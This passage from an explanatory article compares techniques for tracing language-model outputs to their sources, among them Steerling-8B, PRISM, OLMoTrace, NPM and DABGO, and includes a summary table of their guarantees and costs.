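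Both systems keep the claim separate from the quotation, so the reader can compare them, whereas in CoG's text about *Dune* the copied phrases are themselves the claims.

### Models built to trace their own outputs

Some developers have tried to build attribution into the model. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter model. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to its training data.

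The accompanying report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), shows that the last of these only retrieves the pieces of training text whose vectors are most similar to a given output. It therefore finds paraphrases that OLMoTrace would miss, but similarity is no better proof of influence than matching words are. Because the vectors come from the model itself, they might be a better guide to what the model treats as similar. People may not see the same similarity, as Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photos illustrate.

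Most users also can't try tracing to training data yet. Guide Labs says the released software doesn't directly support it and asks anyone interested to get in touch.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. If so, building in interpretability has not severely hurt the model's performance. But comparisons with other companies' models can't show how much interpretability affects performance, because those models differ in many other ways. That would require a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

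*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, which is closer to phrase copying in one respect. The model's predictions pass through a set of learned prototypes, and for each token the system can list which prototypes were active and how much each one raised or lowered the token's score. These contributions are part of the calculation that produced the token, much like the terms in NPM's sum. However, the prototypes are not documents, and connecting them to particular sources is still future work, so PRISM can't yet give the reader a source to look up.

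### How the methods compare

| Method | When the source is fixed | Is the match guaranteed? | Is influence shown? | Loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | together with the words | yes | partly, as each occurrence's share of the score | can only fill blanks |
| CoG, Cao and colleagues' model | together with the words | yes, but only for copied phrases | partly, since the source's context affects the score | unknown for large models |
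| OLMoTrace | afterwards | yes, for the matches it shows | no | none, the model stays the same |
| SEAL | after each string | yes | only that the corpus ruled out other strings | not tested for writing |
| Quote-Tuning | never, unless a search follows | no, but software can check | no | 0.7 to 1.6 points on four tests |
| Claude's citations | while the model writes | yes for the quotation, not for the claim | no | no figure published |
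| Steerling-8B | afterwards | no, the texts are only similar | no | "within range" of models trained on more data |
| PRISM | no document yet | no | yes, for prototypes | not comparable |
| DABGO | afterwards | no | estimated, and checked by retraining | none, the model stays the same |

Someone who needs the exact wording of a contract or a medical guideline can look it up in the original document, and storing a pointer to that document takes a tiny fraction of the space that phrase copying needs. Like phrase copying, a search engine can search a corpus far too large to fit in a prompt, and it can pass the best passages to a model that cites them.

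NPM can calculate how much of the winning phrase's score came from each occurrence of the phrase. Such a number is harder to get from ordinary models. Claude's citations and OLMoTrace's matches don't include one. DABGO can estimate one for training texts, but only through extra computation after the model has written its answer.
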